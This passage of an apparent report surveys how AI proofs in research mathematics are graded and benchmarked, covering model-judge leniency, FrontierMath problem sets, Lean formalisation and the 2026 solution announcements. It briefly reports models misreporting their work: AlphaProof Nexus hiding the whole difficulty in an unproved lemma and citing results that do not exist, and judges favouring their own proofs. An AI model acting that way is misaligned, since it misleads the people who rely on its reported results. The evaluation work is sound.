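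Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, found the same trade-off on 21 proofs from First Proof's first batch, 10 of them invalid. A model that read each proof as a whole caught 8 of the 10. Sun's stricter checker, which had to expand every step and name the source of every theorem used, caught all 10 but failed to verify 3 of the 11 valid proofs. With so few proofs, the Wilson interval for the first model's false acceptance rate runs from 6% to 51%.

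### Where the mistakes come from

The two invalid proofs that the simple reader accepted made false mathematics look rigorous, in areas the model didn't know well. QEDBench has an easier example to follow, about the plane dual of a network drawn on paper. The dual has a point for each region of the drawing and a line across each edge. One solver never stated the required condition that the network be connected. The experts gave the proof 0.5, while a Claude judge gave it 0.9 and praised its structure.

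A judge sometimes finds the flaw in a proof but still marks it generously. GPT-5.2 Pro pointed out that one construction failed for half the cases in the problem, but gave it 0.5 for partial progress. It also gave up to 0.5 to submissions that consisted of the problem statement and an error message. These marks are below the pass line, so they distort average scores but not pass rates.

**Unfamiliar but correct arguments.** In one of Sun's false rejections, on First Proof's question 7, the checker rejected a proof for assuming that a certain kind of group can be written as matrices. The general definition doesn't guarantee this, but specialists in the area assume it when they write.

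Models also sometimes prove a result by a different route from the human author's. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had three models prove each of the 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements* from the earlier ones. The proofs took a valid route different from Euclid's about 27% of the time for Claude Opus 4.6, 35% for GPT-6 Astra and 7% for Claude Fable 5.1. These percentages won't carry over to research, because the *Elements* covers elementary geometry and number theory. At research level, the Ramanujan Challenge also received correct proofs that differed from the official ones.

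A grader that only checks whether a solution resembles the official one would reject many correct proofs that take a different approach. QEDBench's experts were instructed to give full credit for any complete argument. But withholding the reference proof can make cheap judges less accurate, and unsolved problems have no reference proof to provide. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) gave judges a reference solution for each of 30 olympiad-style problems. On a sample of 200 proofs, the cheap model GPT-OSS-120B agreed with human pass/fail decisions 87.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 agreed 85.5% of the time, a difference within the noise. Grayzel contrasts this with work by Naik and colleagues, whose cheap judges had no reference and were about 10% less accurate than the leading models.

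A model that grades proofs might favour those written in its own style. Gonzalez and colleagues tested for this after adjusting for the experts' scores and each judge's general strictness. Gemini scored proofs from its own model family 0.033 higher on the 0-to-1 scale, and the effects for the other families were within 0.015 of zero. These effects were much smaller than the judges' general leniency.

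Two of the models used as judges, Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick, tended to give higher scores to proofs with more mathematical typesetting, though the correlations were only 0.17 and 0.16. GPT-5.2 Pro's scores showed no such tendency.

### MathArena's precautions

MathArena has tried several ways of controlling these biases, mostly on student competitions. For a 2025 university contest, two team members wrote a rubric for each of the ten problems. Each marked five problems and reviewed the other's marking of the remaining five. The official jury of the Putnam competition marked AI solutions and knew that they came from AI, but not which model wrote them. The jury of Hungary's Miklós Schweitzer competition didn't know that AI had written any of the solutions.

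Hiding authorship from graders only works if the proof itself doesn't reveal it. In Li and colleagues' study, different Claude runs proving the same proposition cited sets of earlier results that overlapped by 68% on average, but overlapped with the human proof's set by only 37%. The models built more from definitions and axioms. An experienced grader may learn to recognise that pattern even after someone has tidied the wording.

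Dekoninck and colleagues used both models and human review to grade solutions to the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted the rubrics, but several were too rigid to allow small variations on valid approaches, and the team rewrote most of them heavily. Gemini also rewrote every solution in a standard format so that presentation would matter less. Three models then marked each solution. If their marks roughly agreed, the team kept the lowest, because it had found model judges too generous. Otherwise, the team gave each model the others' assessments and had it mark the solution again. Finally, the team reviewed every solution by hand.

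| Solver | After human review | Jury of three | GPT-5.4 as judge | Claude Opus 4.6 as judge | Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 95.2% | 95.8% | 95.8% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 73.8% | 74.4% | 80.4% | 85.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 46.4% | 47.0% | 58.9% | 66.1% |

As a judge, Opus was about equally lenient to its own proofs and Gemini's. It restored about 22% of the points that human reviewers took off its own proofs and 23% of those they took off Gemini's. It added 12 points to its own score and only 6 to Gemini's because its own proofs had lost more points. Gemini restored 44% of its own lost points and 36% of Opus's, which might be slight favouritism, but six problems are too few to tell.

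The jury's near-perfect match with the final scores is weaker evidence of its accuracy than it seems, because the reviewers had the jury's explanations and, on the two geometry problems, assumed that the jury had already found every flaw.

MathArena's BrokenArXiv test avoids the need to check proofs. Models must try to prove statements that recent papers have shown to be false, so any claimed proof must be wrong, and the judge only has to recognise whether the model claims one. The judge agreed with a human on 95 of 100 responses, and three of the five disagreements were the human's mistakes. However, the test measures only whether models are honest about failing, not whether they can prove anything.

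### What grading errors do to a trend

Suppose a model truly solves a share t of the problems and submits a wrong proof for each of the others. If the judge accepts a share a of wrong proofs and rejects a share r of right ones, then

measured score = (1 − r) × t + a × (1 − t)

A judge that accepts 10% of wrong proofs and rejects 5% of right ones understates a model's improvement. If 20% of the model's proofs are right, it scores 0.95 × 20 + 0.10 × 80 = 27%. If 80% are right, it scores 0.95 × 80 + 0.10 × 20 = 78%. A real gain of 60 points is therefore measured as 51.

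The next table applies the formula to error rates from the studies above. Grayzel's rates come from two ways of combining the votes of three cheap models that marked 1,000 proofs.

| Judge | Wrong accepted | Right rejected | Score at true 20% | Score at true 80% | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 10% | 5% | 27% | 78% | 51 |
| Majority vote (Grayzel) | 16% | 9% | 31% | 76% | 45 |
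| Unanimous vote (Grayzel) | 7% | 22% | 21% | 64% | 43 |
| Graders alone (Sorani and colleagues) | 12% | 28% | 24% | 60% | 36 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (Gonzalez and colleagues) | 38% | 9% | 49% | 81% | 32 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Gonzalez and colleagues) | 75% | 2% | 79% | 93% | 14 |

Like FrontierMath's faulty answer key, every judge here makes progress look smaller than it is. With Llama 4 Maverick as the judge, a model that quadrupled its success rate would appear to have improved only from 79% to 93%. In principle, one can correct for this by solving the formula for t, but a bad judge magnifies any error in the measured score. With Llama, an error of one point in the measured score becomes an error of more than four points in the corrected one.

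A judge whose error rates stay fixed can't create a jump, though. The formula is a straight line in t, so steady progress still looks steady and a real jump just looks smaller. A change of judge can create a jump. If four successive models had true rates of 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%, and the test switched from Grayzel's unanimous vote to the majority vote after the second model, the measured scores would be 35%, 42%, 61% and 69%. The new voting rule would account for 12 points of the 19-point rise in the middle, which would look like a level shift. The opposite switch would give 46%, 54%, 49% and 56%, an apparent setback during steady progress.

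Rescoring the old results corrects for a change in grading, as it does for other changes to a test. This is cheap with model judges, since Grayzel's three models together cost less than a cent per proof.

The same judge's error rates can also change from one model to the next. Better models may write wrong proofs that are harder to catch, like GPT-5.5 Pro's attempt at First Proof's problem 5. If a judge's false acceptance rate rose from 10% to 30% between two models that both truly solve half the problems, the newer one would score ten points higher. Experts would have to mark a fresh sample of the newer model's proofs to detect this.

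## Benchmarks of unsolved problems

A benchmark of unsolved problems has no answer key that could leak or contain errors, and it needs no judge if a computer can check the solutions. But a model can still find or remember a solution that the testers don't know about. This happened publicly to OpenAI in October 2025.

### What "open" means

The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs erdosproblems.com, a catalogue of the problems that Paul Erdős posed. That October, OpenAI's vice president for science, Kevin Weil, claimed in a post that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved Erdős problems" and made progress on 11 more. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". The Decoder explains that "open" on Bloom's site only means that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published papers that he had missed, and Weil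 deleted the post.

In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke describe giving GPT-5 every problem marked open and telling it to search online for a solution or partial progress. It returned references, most of them accurate, including earlier solutions to ten problems. The mistake was in the announcement, although Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, blamed the model, writing that it had scraped answers off the internet and passed them off as its own.

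Some of those solutions were hard to find. Problem 1043 asks whether a certain kind of region in the plane always casts a shadow of length at most 2 in some direction. Christian Pommerenke settled it in 1961 in a brief remark between two theorems, and the remark relied on an earlier paper in German. The published review of his article did not mention the solution.

A proof that a model recalls without its source is harder to identify as existing work than one found through a literature search, which gives people a reference to check. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 about a problem on error-correcting codes that had interested them for years. After several wrong arguments, it produced an elegant and apparently new proof of a lower bound. They later learned that Noga Alon had posted the same proof nearly three years earlier.

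The problem continued into 2026. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a group of Erdős problems that GPT-5.2 Pro solved in January 2026. One of them, problem 397, turned out to have been a question on China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Counting rediscovered solutions together with new ones also makes success rates misleading. A Google study of 700 Erdős problems marked open had 13 successes (1.9%), but *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that these include solutions found in the literature, and that nobody had established that all 700 problems were really open. Google's Aletheia agent solved four of the problems (0.6%) by itself.

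Bloom and others now post literature searches that found no solution on the site, as informal evidence that a problem is still unsolved. Choosing famous problems also helps, because specialists are more likely to know if somebody has solved one.

### FrontierMath: Open Problems

In January 2026, Epoch AI released a pilot set of 14 problems that mathematicians had tried and failed to solve. The contributors estimated how many people had seriously attempted each problem, with answers from 2–4 to 50–100. They also guessed how long the best-placed mathematician would need for an even chance of solving it, with answers from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years.

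Each problem is graded for importance in advance, so that people can't make that judgment only after an AI system has solved it. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* defines the four grades.

| Grade | Standard | Example from the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | At least ten years old, and at least two independent teams have tried it | Find graphs that prove a lower bound on a Ramsey number |
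| Solid result | A strong researcher in the area would be happy if this were their typical output | Construct certain surfaces with arbitrarily many singular points |
| Major advance | A typical mathematician in a broad area, such as number theory, would take note | Find a degree-23 polynomial whose symmetries form the Mathieu group M23 |
| Breakthrough | A typical mathematician in any area would want to know | Find an algorithm that decides whether a knot has unknotting number one |

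Every problem comes with a verifier, a program that checks proposed solutions. For M23, the model must supply a polynomial. Nobody knew how to find a suitable one, but software can quickly test a candidate's symmetries. Other problems require a construction that works for every whole number. For these, the verifier runs the model's algorithm on a few numbers too large for brute-force search. Passing is strong evidence of a general solution, but not a proof.

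These verifiers can confirm that an object has the required property, but they usually can't confirm that no such object exists. Epoch AI guesses that between 10% and 40% of the problems have no solution that a verifier could accept, so a score near 100% is unlikely.

Epoch sells access to the verifiers, and OpenAI is the only buyer so far. OpenAI can check its models' attempts as often as it likes, while others have to email their solutions to Epoch. Because the problems are unsolved, OpenAI has no answers to leak. Buyers must report any success to Epoch and to the problem's contributor.

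In the pilot, Epoch tried GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think through their ordinary web apps. The models could generally solve "warm-up" versions with known answers. On the unsolved problems, they sometimes tried numerical optimisation when the problem probably needed a new idea, and sometimes identified the problem as open and stopped working on it.

The benchmark grew to 50 problems in July. Epoch now runs each major new model four times per problem, with web search, Python and a command line, and up to a million tokens of output per run. It retires a problem once somebody solves it, because later models could look up the solution. The benchmark therefore has no percentage score for each model, only a record of which problems have been solved and how important they were.

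### The first solution

The first problem to be solved came from the mathematician Will Brian. It was a conjecture that he and Paul Larson had made in a 2019 paper and had since failed several times to prove.

A hypergraph is a set of points together with some groups of those points. For any selection of groups, we can count the points that lie in exactly one selected group. H(n) is the largest number of points a hypergraph can have if every point is in some group and this count never exceeds n. For example, a hypergraph can have points 1, 2 and 3 and groups {1, 2} and {1, 3}. Selecting either group alone gives a count of 2. Selecting both also gives 2, because point 1 lies in both groups and is not counted. H(2) is therefore at least 3.

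Brian and Larson had a construction with kₙ points, where k₁ = 1 and

kₙ = ⌊n/2⌋ + k₍⌊n/2⌋₎ + k₍⌊(n+1)/2⌋₎

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. The formula gives 3 points for n = 2, 8 for n = 4 and 43 for n = 15. The task was to write a Python function that takes n and prints a hypergraph that beats kₙ by a constant factor, starting no later than n = 15.

In March 2026, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price obtained a solution to the Ramsey-style hypergraph problem from GPT-5.4 Pro. Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs* quotes Brian as calling it "an exciting solution to a problem I find very interesting". He had wondered whether this approach might work, but it had seemed hard to carry out. The solution removes an inefficiency in the old construction, and its lower bound matches the upper bound that he and Larson already had. *FrontierMath Ramsey Hypergraphs in Lean* contains a computer-checked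 version of the lower bound.

A reader of Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* objected that the people involved had merely found the right series of prompts. Garry's List gives this objection some support, reporting that GPT-5.4 Pro had solved none of the open problems when first evaluated. But Epoch then tested six other models on the problem in a fixed harness, with four runs each.

| Model | Runs that solved it |
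|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 of 4 |
| GPT-5.4 (ordinary version) | 2 of 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 of 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 of 4 |
| Kimi K2.5 Thinking | 0 of 4 |

The first three models therefore didn't depend on a clever user. They probably didn't just look up the published solution either, because the other three had the same harness and failed. If all 24 runs had been equally likely to succeed, the chance of all five successes coming from the first three models would have been about 2%.

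OpenAI's and Anthropic's models probably improved at this problem from one generation to the next. Epoch couldn't make the same comparison for Google's models because Gemini 3 Pro was no longer available. The improvement needn't have been a jump, since with one problem and all-or-nothing marking, a modest gain in ability can raise a success rate from near zero to 25% or 50%. Epoch didn't check whether the three successful models could prove that their constructions work for every n.

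### Changing what counts

The hypergraph problem is no longer in the benchmark because Epoch AI decided in July that it had never been notable enough, whatever the merits of the solution. A conjecture from 2019 also falls short of the ten-year minimum. Epoch removed two other problems because their verifiers couldn't reliably recognise correct solutions. One of those was the knot problem, the pilot's example of a breakthrough.

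Deciding whom to credit was just as awkward. A team found an M23 polynomial with AI help in August, and one member said that nobody could draw a sharp line between the human and AI contributions. Epoch recorded the problem as solved by humans, because at the time it credited AI only when AI had clearly contributed the core ideas. A day later it provisionally credited AI with a Hadamard matrix of order 668, which a team of three people and Claude had found. A Hadamard matrix is a grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places.

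On 16 September Epoch added a third label, "human + AI", for solutions in which AI was instrumental but not autonomous. It relabelled several problems and suggested that anyone who needs only two labels count these problems as solved by AI. A chart that follows this suggestion will show more AI solutions than one drawn the day before, although no model solved a new problem in between.

### FrontierMath Erdős

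Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős, unlike Open Problems, gives each model a score. Bloom chose the 68 conjectures he thought most interesting and difficult from the 652 Erdős problems still open on his site in August 2026. He had criticised using his whole catalogue as a benchmark because many of its problems were obscure and could be solved by routine methods. A human solution to any of the 68 would merit a paper in a high-level journal. He estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre.

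The model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. It gets one attempt, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. It has no internet access but can use computer algebra software and 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, while Claude Fable 5, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved none.

One of the two was problem 126, which is about how many different primes divide at least one of the sums you get by adding every pair from any n whole numbers. Erdős and Paul Turán proved in 1934 that this count grows at least as fast as log n, and Erdős later asked for a proof that it grows faster. GPT-6 Astra used a fairly short and elementary argument to prove that it grows at least as fast as √n, a much stronger bound. The other was problem 74, about infinite networks, where the model disproved what Erdős and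 two colleagues had suspected.

Epoch also gave GPT-6 Astra further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups. The next table includes the attempts from the scored run.

| Problem | Attempts that solved it | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 dates from 1931. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two selections have the same sum, such as {1, 2, 4, 8}. The set {3, 5, 6, 7} also works, and its largest member is 7 instead of 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest member of such a set of n numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra disproved this by showing that the largest member can be an arbitrarily small fraction of 2ⁿ if n is large enough.

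That solution came during the scored run but didn't count. OpenAI hadn't yet published GPT-6 Astra's prices, so the harness charged it at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, which were about half as high. Adamczewski and Bloom later recalculated the costs and disallowed the $405 solution. The model had planned its work around the wrong budget, so it might have behaved differently under the correct one.

The repeated attempts also show that the gap between GPT-6 Astra and the other four models wasn't luck. GPT-6 Astra solved problems 74 and 126 in all ten attempts, each for under $300, while the others failed in all eight of theirs. Without the repeated attempts, two successes against none in 68 problems would be weak evidence.

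### When the Lean statement is wrong

Lean can't check whether a formal statement matches the intended one, and the word "density" has caused more than one mismatch. The density of a set of whole numbers is the value that the set's share of the numbers up to N approaches as N grows. The even numbers have density 1/2, but the numbers that start with the digit 1 have no density because their share never settles. It is 1/9 at 999, rises to about 5/9 at 1,999 and falls back to 1/9 at 9,999. This set has a lower density of 1/9 and an upper density of 5/9. A Lean statement that it "has positive density" is therefore false only because the share has no limit, which probably wouldn't interest whoever asked the question.

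*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) reports this issue with two Erdős problems. The paper's system found proofs that relied on the strict reading, and the problems' wording was then amended. For one of them, the first part of problem 741, the system disproved the strict version and proved the version with upper density, while the version with lower density remains open.

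Sometimes nobody is sure what the original question was. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes the first Erdős problem that people recognised as solved autonomously by AI with no earlier solution in the literature. An early proof settled one version of the problem, but it was unclear whether that was the intended one, and a further proof was needed.

Of the 68 statements in FrontierMath Erdős, 50 came from *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a public library that Google DeepMind maintains. When the library had several versions of a problem, Bloom chose the most faithful one. AI wrote the other 18, and Bloom reviewed each one. Epoch AI says in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) that its staff are not Lean experts, that errors may remain, and that it was seeking further review.

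Translation into Lean also affects how much a solution adds to a score. The Hadwiger–Nelson problem asks how many colours it takes to paint the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7. Each Lean task must be a statement that is either true or false, so the problem became three tasks, one for each number. A proof that the answer is 5 would settle all three tasks, compared with GPT-6 Astra's total score of two.

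Requiring proofs in Lean can also hide a success. When an OpenAI model settled the Erdős unit distance problem, its written proof took 18 pages. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep theorem that the written proof could cite. A model with a $300 budget could solve such a problem and still score zero because it couldn't afford to write the proof in Lean.

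### The same conjectures with newer models

Tsoukalas and colleagues at Google DeepMind had published the first large search of this kind in May 2026. Their system, AlphaProof Nexus, starts with a Lean file that has a gap where the proof should be. Copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro fill in parts of the proof, compile the file and use the error messages to revise. They can pass smaller steps to AlphaProof, a specialised Lean prover. They also share a pool of unfinished proofs, which a cheaper model ranks by how promising they look.

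AlphaProof Nexus solved 9 of the 353 Erdős statements then available in Lean, at a few hundred dollars each. GPT-6 Astra also scored 3%, but on very different problems. The 353 statements were the ones volunteers had happened to translate, and they included parts and variants of problems. Adamczewski and Bloom count seven separate problems behind the nine solved statements and consider four of them unambiguously resolved. For problem 138, AlphaProof Nexus proved only a variant. The main question is one of Bloom's 68, and GPT-6 Astra didn't solve it.

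When AlphaProof Nexus failed, it often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the problem in slightly different words, even when instructed not to. In other cases it relied on "known" results that don't exist. A human or model judge might have missed some of these errors, but Lean rejected them all.

The group also tried 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a public catalogue of number patterns. Gemini translated them into Lean. To catch bad translations, the system first had to prove that the formal definition correctly produced the first few terms of the sequence. It solved 44 conjectures that a manual review found to be correctly stated and previously unproved.

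*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) tested general-purpose models with a few basic tools on the same 492 conjectures. The table shows these results alongside those on Bloom's problems.

| Problems | System | Limit per problem | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 492 OEIS conjectures | AlphaProof Nexus | – | 9% |
| 492 OEIS conjectures | Gemini 3.5 Flash | $50 | 22% |
| 492 OEIS conjectures | GPT-5.5 | $50 | 26% |
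| 492 OEIS conjectures | Claude Opus 4.8 | $50 | 30% |
| 100 of the 492 | GPT-5.6 Sol | $200 | 43% |
| 100 of the 492 | Claude Fable 5 | $200 | 44% |
| 68 Erdős problems | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 | $300 | 0% |
| 68 Erdős problems | GPT-6 Astra | $300 | 3% |

The rise from 9% to 30% looks like a jump, and the cost per solution was similar, at around $10. Adamczewski takes it as a sign that simple tools work better than an elaborate search. But Claude Opus 4.8 is also about three months newer than Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from the model and how much from the harness. Nobody reviewed the newer solutions for mistranslated conjectures, which are probably easier to solve. Adamczewski rechecked Opus 4.8's proofs with a second program, removed five whose conjectures had defective Lean statements, and added two rejected proofs that turned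 out to be valid, which lowered the total from 147 to 144.

Quadrupling the spending limit probably accounts for about six of the 14 percentage points between 30% and 44%, since success rose by about ten points for each tenfold increase in spending. Adamczewski found that the two newest models led the previous generation by only a few points at the same budget, and concluded that they were not a qualitative jump.

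These conjectures are much less prominent than Bloom's. One prolific mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of them, and 47% concern sequences for which the encyclopedia lists no references or links.

### What a fixed set shows, and what a zero hides

Companies usually announce the open problems that their models solved, without saying how many they tried or what the failures cost. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao on this: "Successes are announced and failures are not." A benchmark with a fixed set of problems and a fixed budget includes the failures too. The scored run of GPT-6 Astra cost about $20,000 and solved two problems, or about $10,000 per solution. All the attempts together cost over $220,000 and solved five Erdős problems, one of them from 1931, so the three additional solutions cost an average of more than $60,000 each. The model solved none of 56 other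 problems in 172 completed attempts.

A fixed set can still be too hard to show progress. GPT-5.5 solved 26% of the OEIS conjectures, and Claude Fable 5 solved 44% of a smaller sample with a larger budget, but both scored zero on Bloom's 68 Erdős problems. Scores on the Erdős problems would stay at zero until a first success, even if successive models had been improving steadily. By Wilson's method, a model that fails all 68 could still have a true success rate of about 5%, which is higher than GPT-6 Astra's score.

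The first scores also soon became outdated as a guide to what AI could do. By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions, according to Epoch AI's page for the benchmark. Many came from a large set of proofs that OpenAI released that month, and some of those still needed checking. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) noted in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that OpenAI's Lean statements matched the original problems.

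The count of 17 includes solutions by anyone, at any cost, so the rise from 2 problems to 17 doesn't measure one model's progress. It does show that a larger effort or a better system could solve many of the problems GPT-6 Astra failed on.

None of the models Epoch had tested by then could have learned the new solutions in training. Later models might, so Epoch plans to compare models only on problems that were still unsolved when their training data ended. Removing the 17 solved problems leaves 51, which are presumably harder, so a new model could score lower than GPT-6 Astra and still be better at mathematics.

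## Open problems solved by OpenAI and Anthropic models in 2026

The October release that settled many of Bloom's 68 problems was OpenAI's fourth big mathematical announcement in under five months. Unlike with a benchmark, the company chooses an announcement's problems and date, and outsiders couldn't run the models behind most of these announcements. But the announcements also contain much harder mathematics than any of the tests, so they seem to offer the strongest case for a jump.

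### The sequence

| Date (2026) | Result | Model | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May | Disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture | Unnamed OpenAI model | – |
| 1 August | Ten results on long-open problems | Internal version of Astra (OpenAI) | About $2,000 in tokens |
| August | Better bound on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function | Unreleased Claude (Anthropic) | – |
| 8 September | Solution of the Navier–Stokes problem | Internal OpenAI model, 10,000 agents | Millions of dollars |
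| 6 October | 372 results | Internal OpenAI model | Three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result, on average |
| 26 October | Local smoothing conjecture proved, Exponential Time Hypothesis refuted | OpenAI models | – |
| 20 November | Riemann hypothesis proved | Claude, guided by a mathematician | – |

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the total cost of finding the August solutions at roughly $2,000, at the prices of Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is about $200 a result, though some readers took it as $2,000 each. The total doesn't include writing the papers or failed attempts at other problems. Noam Brown of OpenAI confirmed that there were such failures but didn't say how many, in a post quoted in the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

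The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. OpenAI's model showed that a smooth flow governed by these equations can become infinitely fast at some point, which had been an open question. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, this was the second of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, to be solved.

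Two of the October results appear in OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. One concerns the local smoothing conjecture, from 1991, which limits how sharply waves can focus on average over time. The other disproves the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that the worst-case time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of choosing true or false for each variable so that all of a list of short conditions hold. OpenAI also announced an existence proof in particle physics, which physicists were still vetting in November.

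The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is that all the "nontrivial" zeros of the zeta function lie on one vertical line. Their positions determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof in 17 million lines of Lean. Two Lean organisations confirmed it the next day.

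Alpöge says he steered the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late on (MoveTheNeedle.news, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, 2026). He has not published a version in ordinary language. He first said it would exceed 250,000 pages, then admitted he was joking and put the real figure at 60,000 (Landymore, *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

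### What was new in the unit distance proof

The May result concerns a question Erdős asked in 1946 about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. Placing the points 1 apart in a row gives n − 1 pairs. A square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n, because each point away from the edge has four neighbours and each pair involves two points.

Erdős got more pairs by shrinking the grid. On a grid with spacing 1, 16 points (a, b) are at distance √65 from the centre, because they satisfy a² + b² = 65. They are (8, 1), (7, 4) and the versions with the coordinates swapped or made negative. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 reduces those distances to 1. Each point away from the edge then has 16 partners, which makes about 8n pairs.

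The number 65 works well because it is 5 × 13, and both primes break up further in the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi with a and b whole and i the square root of −1. There, 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Taking one factor from each pair and multiplying them gives a grid point at distance √65. Each further prime of this type doubles the number of choices, so 5 × 13 × 17 = 1,105 gives 32 partners. But the primes keep getting larger, and the grid has to be bigger than the distance. With n points, the best total is therefore about

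n^(1 + C/log log n)

for some constant C. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better.

OpenAI (2026) reports that its model found arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, for infinitely many n and a fixed δ above zero. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that δ = 0.014 works. For a million points, n^0.014 is only about 1.2, but the conjecture was about the rate of growth. The best upper bound is still the one from 1984, with an exponent of 4/3.

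The proof follows Erdős's strategy but replaces the Gaussian integers with larger number systems that have more symmetry. In a large enough system, one small prime can split into many factors, so the choices don't have to come from ever larger primes. To prove that suitable systems exist, the model used infinite class field towers, which are endless sequences of number systems, each built on the last. Number theorists knew these tools well, but nobody had successfully applied them to this problem.

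Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* quotes the Fields medallist Tim Gowers as saying that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics* "without any hesitation", and that no earlier AI proof came close. Thomas Bloom was a little more reserved, giving "a moderated yes" to the question of whether the proof had taught mathematicians something about discrete geometry. He and three colleagues soon used related techniques to disprove the real-number version of another Erdős conjecture, which is decent evidence that the idea is useful beyond the original problem.

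OpenAI used a general-purpose model without a harness built for the problem. The company was testing it on "a collection of Erdős problems" but didn't give the size of the collection or the number of failures, so the success rate across the collection is unknown. It later measured how often its models solved the unit distance problem with different amounts of computation.

### The October release as a measurement

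In its October release, OpenAI reported giving its model about 4,000 problems. It published 722 papers, which it sorted into 372 results. Leech and colleagues report that the company counts 63% of the 372 as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. By their count, 42% had a complete Lean proof.

| What counts as a success | Number | Share of about 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Any result | 372 | 9.3% |
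| A full solution | about 234 | 5.9% |
| A result with a Lean proof | about 156 | 3.9% |

Chance hardly affects the 9.3% figure, because it is based on 4,000 problems. Its standard error is about half a percentage point, whereas First Proof's scores have standard errors of around 15 points. The main uncertainties are how OpenAI chose the problems and whether the proofs are right.

The known errors barely change the rate. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within 24 hours of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Leech and colleagues count 14 more that needed repairs, which they consider normal for research mathematics. If all three withdrawn manuscripts had been counted as full solutions, removing them would lower the rate from 5.9% to 5.8%.

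Those are only the errors that people found in the first few days, and 216 results had no Lean proof. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the computer science and combinatorics papers, quotes OpenAI's warning that some of these "could have issues". Even if a fifth of the 216 were wrong, the overall rate would still be about 8%. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the share with formal proofs lower, at about a third. OpenAI said it would add Lean proofs as it obtained them, so the two figures may come from different days.

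The 372 results amount to fewer than 372 separate achievements because some depend on others. One paper's proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions relies on two other new papers from the release. Nobody had confirmed those two papers when Leech and colleagues wrote, and an error in either could invalidate the proof. One strong theorem can also make several others possible. Four papers in the release cite a proof that the zeta function has no zeros in the outer quarter of the region where they could lie.

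Only 78 of the results are counterexamples. Most of the rest prove or disprove a general statement, and Epoch AI's verifiers for open problems usually couldn't have checked those proofs. One of the combinatorics papers shows that five colours aren't enough for the Hadwiger–Nelson problem, so the answer is six or seven.

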